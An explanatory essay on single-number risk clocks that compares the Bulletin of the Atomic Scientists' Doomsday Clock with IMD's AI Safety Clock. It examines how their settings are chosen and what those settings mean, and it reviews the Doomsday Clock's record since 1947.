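# Single-number risk clocks: the Doomsday Clock and the AI Safety Clock

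## What does the number on a risk clock stand for?

A risk clock is a public symbol that expresses a judgement of catastrophic danger as a time before midnight. The closer the hands are to twelve, the greater the danger in the opinion of the people who set them. The oldest is the Doomsday Clock, which appeared in 1947 on the first magazine cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Scientists who had helped to build the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin in Chicago in 1945, and it is now a non-profit organisation that publishes on nuclear weapons, climate change and new technologies. The Bulletin's panel of experts, the Science and Security Board, sets the clock every year. In its statement of 27 January 2026, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, the board set the hands closer to twelve than ever before.

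The AI Safety Clock is a recent imitation of the Doomsday Clock that tracks only the danger from artificial intelligence. IMD, a business school in Switzerland, started it in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. IMD (2026) moved it from 20 minutes to 18 on 16 March. Neither IMD nor the Bulletin has announced a move since. The web page of the Bulletin's *November 2026* issue still shows 85 seconds, and Talker News, in *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026), expects the next decision in January. IMD has no fixed date for its decisions.

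A clock's keeper is the organisation that sets it and publishes the reasons, and a setting is the time the clock shows after an announced decision. The hands stay still between decisions, so the clock doesn't get closer to midnight just because time passes, and a decision can also move them back. The Doomsday Clock's hands moved twenty-four times in its first seventy-five years, and eight of those moves were away from midnight, according to *The Doomsday Clock*, an interview in The Walrus with Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive.

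### Two midnights

Midnight on a risk clock stands for a catastrophe, which each clock's keeper defines. The Bulletin defines it broadly as "global catastrophe caused by man-made technologies". According to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, midnight in 1947 meant an exchange of nuclear weapons, and the Bulletin began to consider climate change only in 2007. The 2026 statement also covers the misuse of biotechnology and the potential threat of AI. The settings of seven minutes to midnight in 1947 and 85 seconds in 2026 therefore refer to different catastrophes.

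The wider definition is also vaguer. People could say when a nuclear war began, but Bronson conceded on a University of Chicago podcast that climate change has no such clear before and after. She still defended the metaphor, because the climate has tipping points from which the world might never recover, and people would feel their effects only years later. If she is right, people could miss the moment when climate change reached midnight.

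Midnight on IMD's clock is the tipping point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence (UAGI) "could be dangerous for humanity". IMD uses the term UAGI for highly capable AI that acts without human oversight and could do great harm. IMD's texts differ on how severe the danger is. Its *AI Safety Clock* page refers to "significant harm", with examples ranging from disruption in financial markets to mass casualties after an AI system mishandles a power grid. Michael Wade, the IMD professor who introduced the clock, wrote in Time in October 2024 about existential risks, meaning risks to the survival of humanity.

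All of these versions include the word "could", which matters more than the differences between them because it makes IMD's midnight the moment when a catastrophe becomes possible. The Bulletin's midnight is the catastrophe itself. People might live for decades after IMD's midnight without coming to harm, whereas the Bulletin's might leave no survivors.

### Countdown, probability, index

Some clocks show the result of a calculation, and it is easy to assume that every clock's setting does. A computed countdown is a clock whose time follows from data by a stated rule. The best-known example is the Climate Clock, a name that covers at least two projects. The musician David Usher and the climate scientist Damon Matthews launched one in 2015, hosted by Concordia University in Montreal. Artists and activists put up another in September 2020 on a building at Union Square in New York. Both count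 down to when global warming reaches 1.5 degrees Celsius above the pre-industrial level.

There are two simple ways to work out such a date. The first subtracts the warming so far from 1.5 degrees and divides the remainder by the yearly rise. In round numbers, 1.3 degrees of warming leaves 0.2 degrees, which would take a little under seven years at 0.03 degrees a year. The second takes the carbon budget, climate scientists' estimate of how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming reaches the limit, and divides it by annual emissions. A budget of 400 billion tonnes would last ten years at 40 billion tonnes a year.

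The Montreal project updates its clock's date every year using new figures for emissions and warming. The clock pointed to 28 July 2028 in September 2021 and to 21 July 2029 in March 2026. When the New York clock went up, it showed seven years and 102 days remaining, which runs to the end of 2027. The two projects disagree because they use different data and assumptions, and a reader who has both sets of inputs can trace the difference. Both dates assume that the world carries on roughly as it is, whereas the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds does not stand for even a conditional date.

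A clock setting is also not a probability. A useful probability of catastrophe includes a figure, an event and a period. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, gives an example in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. IMD lists other estimates on its page, including computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation. Some of the estimates IMD lists, such as Elon Musk's 20 to 30 percent for an existential AI catastrophe, have no period, which makes them much less useful.

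The Bulletin refers to probability without giving a figure. In its 2026 statement, it recalls a warning that delay "increased the probability of catastrophe", but doesn't say what the probability was before or after. IMD goes further and contrasts its clock with the experts' estimates. It regards most predictions about artificial general intelligence as speculative opinion and considers its own approach more rigorous, though it adds that it does not claim to predict UAGI. The claim to greater rigour is odd, because an 18-minute setting cannot be compared with Hinton's figure or Hubinger's, while those two can at least be compared with each other, allowing for their different periods and conditions.

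The last possibility is an index, a number that statisticians calculate from several weighted indicators. For a consumer price index, a statistical office weights the price changes of goods and services by their share of household spending, then combines them. Anyone with the same prices and weights can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. Bronson told The Walrus that the Doomsday Clock is not calculated this way. Many board members feed data into computers in their own research, she said, but the time is a judgement of whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. IMD's AI Safety Clock is somewhat closer to an index, since it uses a dashboard that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. But IMD combines the results with expert opinion, and its account of the method gives no weights.

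### Order without distance

Bronson's description, safer or riskier than before, fits what statisticians call an ordinal scale, which gives order but not the size of the differences. The chilli symbols on a restaurant menu are an example. A dish with three chillies is hotter than a dish with one, but not necessarily three times as hot, and the step from one chilli to two need not equal the step from two to three. Another restaurant may use a different standard for its chillies.

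The Bulletin's own explanations support this reading. In January 2025 the board moved the hands by one second, from 90 seconds to midnight to 89. On a scale with equal steps, that would be a tiny change, about one percent of the remaining time. In *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asks readers to take it as "an indication of extreme danger". The board conveyed that message by moving the hands at all and by moving them toward midnight.

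In the Time article, Wade took the first setting, 29 minutes to midnight, to mean that uncontrolled artificial general intelligence was "about halfway there", and he called the reading a measure based on hard data. The arithmetic is sound if the clock starts at 11 p.m., which IMD (2024) confirmed. But "halfway" also requires a definition of the state of the world at 11 p.m. and steps of equal size from there to midnight, and IMD's explanation of the clock provides neither. In the same explanation, IMD calls the 29 minutes "a symbolic representation", which is the safer description.

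A setting is also much harder to falsify than it seems. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The Climate Clock's date is falsifiable because thermometers will show whether warming has reached 1.5 degrees by then. A single forecast of a 10 percent chance is harder to refute because it allows for either outcome, but others can score a forecaster's record over many such forecasts. A setting of 85 seconds names no date and no rate, so a year without catastrophe is hardly evidence against it. The accompanying statement does contain checkable claims, for example that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has reached 150 percent of its pre-industrial level. An error there would embarrass the Bulletin, but it would not show what the right number of seconds was.

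### 85 seconds and 18 minutes

Suppose a newspaper reader sees the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight and the AI Safety Clock at 18 minutes in the same week. Because 18 minutes is nearly thirteen times as long as 85 seconds, the reader would naturally conclude that the world is much closer to disaster in general than to disaster from AI, perhaps thirteen times closer.

The two clocks' settings can't be compared directly because their dials cover different ranges. IMD's clock covers a full hour, so 18 minutes is 30 percent of the dial. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who designed the Doomsday Clock, drew only the last quarter of an hour, and she chose the original seven minutes because she liked how it looked. According to National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75*, the hand has left that quarter only once, in 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved and the Bulletin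 set the clock at 17 minutes. On the Bulletin's dial, IMD's 18 minutes would mark a safer moment than the end of the Cold War, but IMD chose that setting to announce that AI had become more dangerous.

Converting both readings to shares of the dial does not make them comparable. Eighty-five seconds is about 9 percent of a quarter-hour, against 30 percent for IMD's clock, but the two shares measure the distance to different midnights, in steps that neither keeper has fixed. We also cannot tell from the readings which clock ought to be nearer to midnight. The Doomsday Clock covers nuclear war and other threats as well as AI, so it ought to be nearer if both clocks warned of the same degree of harm. But IMD's midnight requires only that AI become capable of doing great harm, which must happen before AI can cause a global catastrophe, and that is a reason for the AI clock to be nearer.

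Neither clock's setting gives a number of years, though a date for midnight can be extrapolated from past changes. Between 1947 and 2026 the Doomsday Clock went from seven minutes to 85 seconds, a loss of 335 seconds in 79 years. At that pace it would reach midnight in about 2046. The same calculation from the 1991 setting of 17 minutes gives 2029. IMD's clock lost 11 minutes in its first eighteen months, which would bring midnight in the late summer of 2028. These dates depend almost entirely on where the calculation starts, and they assume that minutes on the dial correspond to months on the calendar, which the keepers deny. When the arms race began in 1949, the Bulletin told Americans that it was not advising them to expect atomic bombs "a month or year from now". IMD compares predicting UAGI to betting on a lottery for which there may be no ticket.

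The number has always been used mainly to attract attention. The Bulletin's editors wanted a designed cover in 1947 to reach a wider audience, and IMD says it modelled its clock on the Doomsday Clock because that clock had raised awareness of nuclear risk. A headline has room for "85 seconds" but not for the reasons behind it, which range from the war in Ukraine to the weakening of American public health agencies. In the six months before IMD last moved its clock, the European Union began to enforce its AI law, which should count towards safety on IMD's own account of regulation, while the Pentagon pressed AI companies to remove safeguards from their models. IMD combined both developments into one two-minute step, so a person who knows only the new setting cannot tell that they pointed in opposite directions, or how much weight each received. Both clocks therefore raise the question of whether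 the attention a single number attracts justifies the information it leaves out.

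## How is the Doomsday Clock set?

The Doomsday Clock's first setting, seven minutes to midnight, was a design choice and did not come from any estimate of danger. In 1947 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was about to turn from a newsletter into a magazine, and its co-editor Hyman Goldsmith asked Martyl Langsdorf for a cover. Langsdorf was a landscape painter whose husband, a physicist, had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. She first considered using the letter U, the symbol for uranium. But after listening to the scientists argue about the bomb and their duty to inform the public, she sketched a clock to suggest that not much time remained to bring atomic weapons under control. She chose seven minutes because it "looked good to my eye", as Kennette Benedict quotes her in the Bulletin's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015). The Clock has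 been moved forward or back from that starting point ever since.

The drawing became a gauge in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the Bulletin's other co-editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hand to three minutes to midnight. He alone decided the setting until his death in 1973. Rabinowitch was a scientist, spoke fluent Russian and was a leader of the international disarmament movement, so he could consult well-informed people in many countries, inside and outside government. He printed the reasons for his decisions in the magazine, and readers knew whose judgment it was.

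After Rabinowitch, a board set the Clock. Benedict, the Bulletin's executive director from 2005 to 2015, calls it the Science and Security Board, but a board of that name has existed only since 2008. Before that, the Bulletin had a single Board of Directors, dating from 1945. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board*, a vote in 2008 split it into a Governing Board and the present Science and Security Board.

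Benedict explained the split to John Mecklin, then the magazine's editor in chief, in Mecklin's *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (2025). Soon after she arrived, the Bulletin was so short of money that she had to raise about $30,000 in a week to pay the staff. She wanted one board to look after finances and communications, and another to advise the editors and set the clock. This formally separates setting the clock from raising money, though the two groups overlap a little. The chair of the Science and Security Board also sits on the Governing Board, and in April 2024 the list of clock-setters included Bronson, the chief executive.

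Benedict also turned the decision into a public event. For decades the board had quietly moved the hand every few years with little press attention, according to the University of Chicago's *Setting the Doomsday Clock* (2015). The Bulletin held its first press conference in 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity where Benedict then worked, paid for it. Benedict told Mecklin that she took the job at the Bulletin partly because the foundation's communications staff "drooled over the Doomsday Clock". In January 2007 she staged an announcement on both sides of the Atlantic, with the physicist Stephen Hawking as the main attraction, and CNN broadcast it live. More than 2,000 media outlets covered the 2015 announcement.

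The Bulletin's yearly press conference gives it some reason to move the hands, because an unchanged clock is hardly newsworthy. Even so, the board left the hands where they were in 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024.

### Who sits on the board

The Science and Security Board had eighteen members in April 2024. Going by their biographies, about six worked mainly on nuclear weapons and military affairs, five on climate and energy, and three on disease and biodefence. They included Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who explained the hole in the ozone layer; David Relman, a microbiologist; and Robert Latiff, a retired US Air Force major general. The chair, Daniel Holz, is an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago who helped detect gravitational waves. Jerry Brown, a former governor of California, was executive chair.

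Sixteen of the eighteen board members worked in the United States, one in Britain and one in India. Several had served in American administrations or on the staff of Congress. None worked in Russia or China, although the board's statements address the leaders of both countries. Experts in Moscow or Beijing might well judge some events differently, such as which side's missile programme is more threatening. Rabinowitch tried to allow for this by talking to people in other countries, and today's members also consult colleagues at home and abroad, but the group that sets the clock mostly has the perspective of American universities and policy institutes.

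The board helps choose its own new members, since one of its listed duties is to identify experts who could join. The Bulletin's description of the board mentions neither fixed terms nor selection criteria. Recruiting this way can keep the board's standard of expertise high, because specialists know who is good in their field, but it is also likely to bring in people who already share the board's outlook.

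The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board* (June 2026) announces the board's most recent appointments. Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber security who once worked on arms control for the House Armed Services Committee, previously served on the board from 2016 to 2025. Lewis studies nuclear weapons in Asia and is known for using satellite images and other open sources to work out what governments are doing. He also serves on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's AI models. That work gives him knowledge the board can use, but it also means someone with a tie to a leading AI company will help judge how dangerous AI is.

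### From June to January

The board meets every June and November, according to CNN's *Running the 'Doomsday Clock' is a full-time job. Really* (2018). A Columbia Journalism Review reporter attended the November 2019 meeting in Chicago, which was also a gathering for the Bulletin's supporters. A few hundred people came, including donors, and the day included workshops led by scientists and policy experts, a plenary session and a banquet in a grand hotel.

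Bronson told CNN that the comparison with earlier years depends on two questions: whether humanity is safer than a year ago, and whether it is safer than in all the years since the clock began. In a 2021 interview reprinted in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), she says this is uncomfortable for scientists, whom the Bulletin asks to "set aside all nuance" and choose between better, worse and the same.

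They must also judge matters outside their own fields. A climate scientist, for example, may know very little about laboratory security or missile defence. Bronson says the members deal with this by debating the issues together until they reach a joint judgement. They have a rough order of importance. At a public discussion in February 2024, reported by the Chicago Maroon, Bronson named nuclear weapons and climate change as the two main threats, and said the board watches disruptive technologies largely because they make other threats worse. But this order has no weights, so it does not settle what the board should do if, say, the nuclear danger falls while the climate gets worse.

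Answering Bronson's two questions doesn't directly give a number of seconds, but the board can derive one from the second question if the present resembles some point in the past. In 2018 the members thought the world was about as dangerous as in 1953, when the United States and the Soviet Union had both just tested hydrogen bombs. The clock was set to two minutes in 1953, so the board chose two minutes again. This method stopped working in 2020, when the board chose 100 seconds, which was closer to midnight than any earlier setting. Since then the answer to the second question has mostly been "worse than ever", which fits any number smaller than the previous record.

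Before it decides, the board consults the Board of Sponsors, a group of eminent supporters that Albert Einstein founded. In its annual statements, the Bulletin gives the number of Nobel laureates in this group, which was sixteen in 2015 and eight in 2026. The sponsors lend the clock prestige, but they only give advice, and the Bulletin doesn't report what they advised or whether it changed the result.

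The announcement follows in January, usually at a press conference in Washington with well-known guests. The Bulletin streams it live and publishes a written statement at the same time. The board signs the statement, but the magazine's editor writes it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Mecklin wrote the 2020 statement, which ran to seven pages and was addressed to the "leaders and citizens of the world". He is also listed as editor of the 2025 and 2026 statements.

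The board can also act between Januaries, but it is slow to do so. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the hands stayed at 100 seconds to midnight. Bronson told The Walrus that the members had already accounted for the growing tensions in their previous decision. But that decision had also left the hands at 100 seconds, where they had been since 2020. The board did not move them to 90 seconds until January 2023.

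Rabinowitch had been just as cautious in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. He left the hand at seven minutes during the crisis because, in Benedict's account, too little was known about the standoff or how it would end. In 1963, after the two governments had installed a direct telephone line and signed a treaty against most nuclear tests, he moved it back to twelve minutes. Because its keepers wait until they can see what an event has changed, the clock is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular week is.

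### A doctor's diagnosis

Benedict's FAQ is still the fullest explanation of how the board understands its work. She writes that the Bulletin studies past events and existing trends rather than predicting the future. The members follow statistics such as the number and kinds of nuclear weapons, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, the acidity of the oceans and the rate of sea level rise. They also consider what leaders and citizens are doing about the dangers, and whether governments, markets and other institutions keep their agreements.

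She compares this to a doctor making a diagnosis. A doctor reads laboratory tests and X-rays, talks to the patient and the family, and then forms a judgement that no single test could supply. The board likewise combines measurements with factors that are harder to measure, and sums up what could happen if nobody treats the condition.

The comparison describes the board's method well. An experienced physician does not add up symptoms by a formula, and we don't usually think less of a diagnosis for that. But we trust doctors largely because they have seen the same illness in other patients and learned how it ended. A later test or the course of the illness also often shows when they are wrong. The board has only one civilisation to observe, and that civilisation has never ended. Its members know a great deal about warheads and carbon dioxide, but neither they nor anyone else has had practice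 in judging whether a civilisation is 85 or 100 seconds from catastrophe.

*Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (Levy, 2026) reports that at the 2026 press conference Inez Fung, a climate scientist on the board, compared the warming planet to a patient whose fever is bringing her close to intensive care while "the monitoring devices are going away". She meant the closure of climate monitoring systems around the world. If those closures continue, the part of the board's assessment that rests on measurement will become less certain, and the board will have to rely more on judgement.

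Alexandra Bell, who succeeded Bronson as chief executive, agrees with Benedict. "The clock does not predict the future. It illuminates our current reality," she said at the same event. The Bulletin was less careful in its early years. In 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, it wrote that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" would bring atomic explosions from Moscow to Chicago, which reads as a forecast.

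Bell also calls the clock a metaphor for the amount of danger and "a call to action", according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). Doctors want to prompt action too, such as getting patients to take their medicine. This aim can conflict with describing the danger accurately. A doctor who badly wants a patient to stop smoking has a reason to make the X-ray sound worse than it is, and the board has a similar reason to choose a number that people will notice. That makes it worth seeing how the board chose the number, though it isn't evidence that the board exaggerates.

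### From 89 seconds to 85

In January 2026, the board moved the clock four seconds closer to midnight from the 89 seconds it had announced in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025). In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin blames the move on a "failure of leadership". The board writes that Russia, China, the United States and other major countries became more aggressive and nationalistic instead of heeding the last warning, and that the international cooperation that holds the dangers in check began to collapse.

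The board's one piece of good news on nuclear weapons was that President Trump had tried to stop the war in Ukraine and had even suggested that the major powers denuclearise. But it also cited three conflicts involving nuclear powers: the war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June. China was building more warheads, and the United States was planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system with space-based interceptors, which the board expects to fuel an arms race in space. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was to expire in early February. Holz said there would then be "nothing preventing a runaway nuclear arms race".

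The climate evidence included record temperatures and sea levels. The year 2024 had been the warmest in 175 years of records, 2025 was about as warm, and the average sea level had reached a new high. For the third time in four years, more than 60,000 people in Europe had died from heat. None of the last three UN climate summits had emphasised phasing out fossil fuels, and the Trump administration was dismantling American climate policy.

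The board's first biological concern was mirror life, meaning synthetic cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. No one has made such cells yet, but scientists from nine countries had warned that the cells might escape the normal controls on growth and spread through every ecosystem. The board also cited the possible use of AI to design new pathogens, worries about state weapons programmes, and the decline of public health services in the United States. It was separately concerned about AI in the armed forces and in the spread of false information. Finally, it named the rise of nationalistic autocracy, which it considers a "threat accelerant" that makes the other threats harder to reverse, rather than an existential threat in itself.

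This is a serious list, and readers can look up most of the facts in it. It also shows that the board is loose about which events it counts in a given year. The warning about mirror life dates from December 2024, before the board announced its previous setting. The board may have counted it toward the next setting because the autumn meeting, if held on the usual schedule, had taken place a few weeks before the warning. The board also counted the end of New START while the treaty was still in force. That was reasonable, since everyone knew the date, but it doesn't quite fit Benedict's description of a board that studies past events and existing trends.

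The board ends the statement by asking the United States and Russia to resume talks about limiting their arsenals, and all nuclear-armed states to refrain from test explosions. It wants international agreements and national rules to prevent the creation of mirror life. It urges Congress to support renewable energy, and the United States, Russia and China to agree on guidelines for military AI. In a longer accompanying text on nuclear risk, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that talks between nuclear adversaries and a promise not to resume testing would "help push the Doomsday Clock away from midnight". The board does not say how far any of these steps would move the hands back.

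A reader can answer both of Bronson's questions from the evidence. The members believed that the world was more dangerous than in January 2025 and, since the clock was already at its record, more dangerous than ever. But the evidence doesn't explain why the board moved the clock by four seconds. The board could have published the same reasons and recommendations with a setting of 80 or 88 seconds. A reader also can't tell whether the end of New START accounted for three of the four seconds or half of one, or how much the good news at the start of the year reduced the move.

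The Bulletin's statement contains no vote count, no estimates by individual members, no weights for the different dangers and no rule for converting evidence into seconds. Suppose half the board had wanted 80 seconds and the other half 90, and they had settled on 85. The public would have seen the same number as if everyone had agreed, though a split would reflect much more doubt. Other expert committees that turn mixed evidence into one number do reveal such differences. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee, for example, publishes how each member voted.

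Keeping the debate private may let specialists speak more freely and change their minds more easily, because nobody will quote them afterwards. The Bulletin also wants to reach the public, which is easier with a single message. But the board's members have disagreed on important questions. When Benedict proposed to include climate change in 2007, some of them objected that it would dilute the Bulletin's mission, and the Chicago Tribune made the same criticism. In 2025 she told Mecklin about their resistance, and he remembered that board members were still arguing about climate change when he joined the magazine, four years after the clock had begun to include it. The board has not told the public of any similar argument over the four-second change in January 2026.

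## What does the record since 1947 show?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has moved the Doomsday Clock 27 times since 1947. The table condenses the Bulletin's own list of moves and reasons. The last column gives the American president's party at each announcement (D for Democratic, R for Republican), because critics have often accused the Bulletin of taking sides.

| Year | Setting | Move | Main reasons | President |
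|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 min | (start) | First magazine cover | D |
| 1949 | 3 min | 4 min forward | First Soviet atomic test | D |
| 1953 | 2 min | 1 min forward | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests | R |
| 1960 | 7 min | 5 min back | Superpowers avoid direct clashes; scientists cooperate | R |
| 1963 | 12 min | 5 min back | Partial Test Ban Treaty | D |
| 1968 | 7 min | 5 min forward | Regional wars; French and Chinese bombs | D |
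| 1969 | 10 min | 3 min back | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | R |
| 1972 | 12 min | 2 min back | Treaties on missile launchers (SALT) and missile defence (ABM) | R |
| 1974 | 9 min | 3 min forward | Indian test; superpowers modernise missiles | R |
| 1980 | 7 min | 2 min forward | Stalled arms talks; drift in world affairs | D |
| 1981 | 4 min | 3 min forward | Soviet war in Afghanistan; harder American line | D |
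| 1984 | 3 min | 1 min forward | Superpower dialogue breaks down | R |
| 1988 | 6 min | 3 min back | Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles (INF) | R |
| 1990 | 10 min | 4 min back | Revolutions in Eastern Europe | R |
| 1991 | 17 min | 7 min back | Treaty cutting long-range weapons (START) | R |
| 1995 | 14 min | 3 min forward | Slow disarmament; poorly guarded ex-Soviet sites | D |
| 1998 | 9 min | 5 min forward | Indian and Pakistani tests | D |
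| 2002 | 7 min | 2 min forward | US rejects arms treaties; fear of nuclear terrorism | R |
| 2007 | 5 min | 2 min forward | North Korean test; climate change | R |
| 2010 | 6 min | 1 min back | US-Russian arms talks; Copenhagen climate accord | D |
| 2012 | 5 min | 1 min forward | Little progress on weapons or climate | D |
| 2015 | 3 min | 2 min forward | Climate inaction; new nuclear weapons programmes | D |
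| 2017 | 2 min 30 s | 30 s forward | Trump's remarks on nuclear weapons and climate | R |
| 2018 | 2 min | 30 s forward | North Korean crisis; climate change | R |
| 2020 | 100 s | 20 s forward | Arms control unravels; disinformation | R |
| 2023 | 90 s | 10 s forward | War in Ukraine | D |
| 2025 | 89 s | 1 s forward | Leaders fail to change course | R |
| 2026 | 85 s | 4 s forward | Great-power rivalry; cooperation collapses | R |

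The Bulletin moved the Doomsday Clock's hands seven times in each direction between 1947 and the end of 1991. Since then it has moved them forward twelve times and back only once, by a minute, in January 2010. The last eight moves were all forward, and no earlier run of forward moves was longer than four.

Part of the explanation is that the hands stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, their safest setting ever, and were likely to move closer sooner or later. The 1995 move didn't need a dramatic event. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), the board was trying to reach an American government that it thought complacent and citizens who had grown tired of the subject. The Russian military had mistaken a scientific rocket for a nuclear missile in January 1995, but disappointment that tens of thousands of warheads remained after the Cold War mattered at least as much.

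### From minutes to seconds

Every move through 2015 was at least a minute. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2017 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2017) moved the clock 30 seconds closer to midnight, and the five later moves toward midnight were 30, 20, 10, 1 and 4 seconds. These six moves total 95 seconds, less than the two-minute move in 2015.

The clock's moves can be compared in seconds or as percentages of the time that remained before each move. In December 1991 the clock went from 10 minutes to 17, a gain of seven minutes, or 70 percent. In January 2025 it went from 90 seconds to 89, a loss of one second, or 1.1 percent, and a year later it went from 89 to 85, a loss of four seconds, or 4.5 percent. The 1991 move was 420 times as large as the 2025 move in seconds, but about 63 times as large in percentage terms.

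Neither method gives a believable ranking. Subtraction makes the 1968 move five times as important as the one in 1953, when both superpowers had just tested hydrogen bombs. Division makes the 1960 move the greatest improvement in the clock's history, because going from two minutes to seven multiplied the time by 3.5, compared with 1.7 in 1991. The Bulletin moved the hand in 1960 because the superpowers had avoided direct confrontation in regional conflicts such as the Suez Crisis and their scientists had begun to meet, but the superpowers had signed no arms treaty that year.

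These odd results arise because the scale ends at zero. In 1953 three minutes were left, so Rabinowitch could not have moved the hand forward by five minutes even if he had thought the hydrogen bomb warranted it. The clock now stands at 85 seconds. If the board took off four seconds every January, the clock would show one second in 2047, and the board could not repeat the step in 2048. If it instead took off 4.5 percent each year, the clock would never reach zero. It would show about 34 seconds in 2046, but the yearly steps would have shrunk to less than two seconds, although each was meant to express the same worsening.

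The safe end of the dial is more flexible. The dial covered only 15 minutes because, according to John Simpson, one of the founders, nobody had thought they would need more in their lifetimes. His explanation appears in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' December 1991 editorial, reprinted as *A new era* (2023). When the news was better than the dial could show, the board moved the hand past the edge. The editors acknowledged that directors and sponsors had at first disagreed about the move.

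The board has never moved the hands back since it began counting in seconds, so there is no precedent for how far it would now move them in response to good news. After the test ban in 1963, the hands moved back five minutes. A five-minute move today would make the clock's setting the safest since January 2007, while a five-second move would only return it to the 90 seconds of 2023.

### Seven minutes during the Cuban missile crisis

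In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. He later put the odds of all-out war at between one in three and even. The Doomsday Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis, and the next year Rabinowitch moved it back to twelve minutes to midnight.

The clock was further from midnight in the year of the missile crisis than in 2007, when it stood at five minutes. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls 2007 "far calmer" and considers the comparison proof that the clock is inconsistent. He argues that the settings don't rest on objective indicators of security, and he regards the clock as a political stunt, citing its founder's stated aim of preserving civilisation "by scaring men into rationality".

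One answer, granted even by the science writer Chivers (2020), who thinks the clock is mainly publicity, is that the crisis began and ended within days, before the Bulletin could respond. The public also didn't learn about the most dangerous moment until many years later. American ships were dropping warning charges on a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact and carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain wanted to fire it, and his political officer agreed. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be on board, talked them out of it.

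The Bulletin's contributors still knew enough to be frightened. On 24 October the scientist Harrison Brown began writing a guest editorial for it on a flight to Washington, unsure whether anyone would live to publish it. "Midnight is upon us," he wrote. The Atomic Photographers Guild points out that the clock was still at seven minutes to midnight when the editorial appeared.

Brown was writing about that week, whereas Rabinowitch wanted the clock to reflect "basic changes in the level of continuous danger", not the ups and downs of international politics. A driver who nearly crashes because of bad brakes and then has them repaired is safer than before the near miss. The telephone line between Washington and Moscow and the test ban were repairs of this kind, even though the treaty still allowed underground tests. If the clock measures continuous danger, twelve minutes in 1963 is defensible,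 and Pinker's comparison is much weaker because it depends on one dangerous fortnight in 1962.

But a near miss is also evidence of how great the danger already was. Rabinowitch had moved the hand from two minutes to seven in 1960, largely because the superpowers were avoiding direct confrontation. Less than three years later they had the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War. If Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war was even roughly right, the continuous danger had been much greater than Rabinowitch believed. In that case, his mistake was moving the hand back so far in 1960, which mattered more than leaving it alone in October 1962.

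The clock did better in the early 1980s. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw what looked like five American missiles on his warning system and correctly judged it a false alarm. The editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists knew nothing about this, but in January 1984 they moved the hand from four minutes to three, citing the arms race and an "almost complete breakdown of communication" between the superpowers. False alarms are especially dangerous when the two sides aren't talking, so the editors had recognised the underlying danger.

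Rabinowitch's defence doesn't fit the present clock as well. The board now decides every year, and a change of one second can hardly be a basic change in the level of continuous danger. In January 2018 the board moved the hands partly because of the threats that Donald Trump and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, had exchanged, which were the sort of up and down that Rabinowitch wanted to ignore. The two men met in Singapore that June, but the board left the hands where they were the following January because it thought other dangers had become worse.

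Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's chief executive, often hears people object that the Cuban missile crisis must have been worse than today. She replies, in *A New Nuclear Age* (Roberts, 2026), that leaders made a serious effort to reduce the danger after the crisis and are making almost none now. That helps to explain why the clock was set so far from midnight in 1963, but not why it should be closer to midnight in 2026 than in October 1962, before leaders had made that effort. Scott Sagan, a Stanford scholar of nuclear risk, told Roberts that the last decade was more dangerous than any time "since the height of the Cold War", which leaves open whether the height of the Cold War was worse. Chivers has no doubt that it was, and called it ridiculous to set the clock closer to midnight in 2020 than at the time of the first hydrogen bombs.

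### Fewer warheads, less time

One way to check the Doomsday Clock is to compare it with the number of nuclear warheads in the world, since the clock began as a warning about nuclear weapons.

| Year | Warheads in the world | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | about 70,000 | 3 min |
| 1995 | 35,000 to more than 40,000 | 14 min |
| 2007 | 27,000 | 5 min |
| 2010 | 23,000 | 6 min |
| 2026 | 12,187 | 85 s |

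The first and last figures come from Roberts, who took the latest count from the Federation of American Scientists. Benios, in Scientific American, gave the 2007 total, and the Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group, gave the 2010 total. For 1995, the Los Angeles Times gave the lower figure and the Bulletin the higher. The gap may come from retired warheads, which only some counts include.

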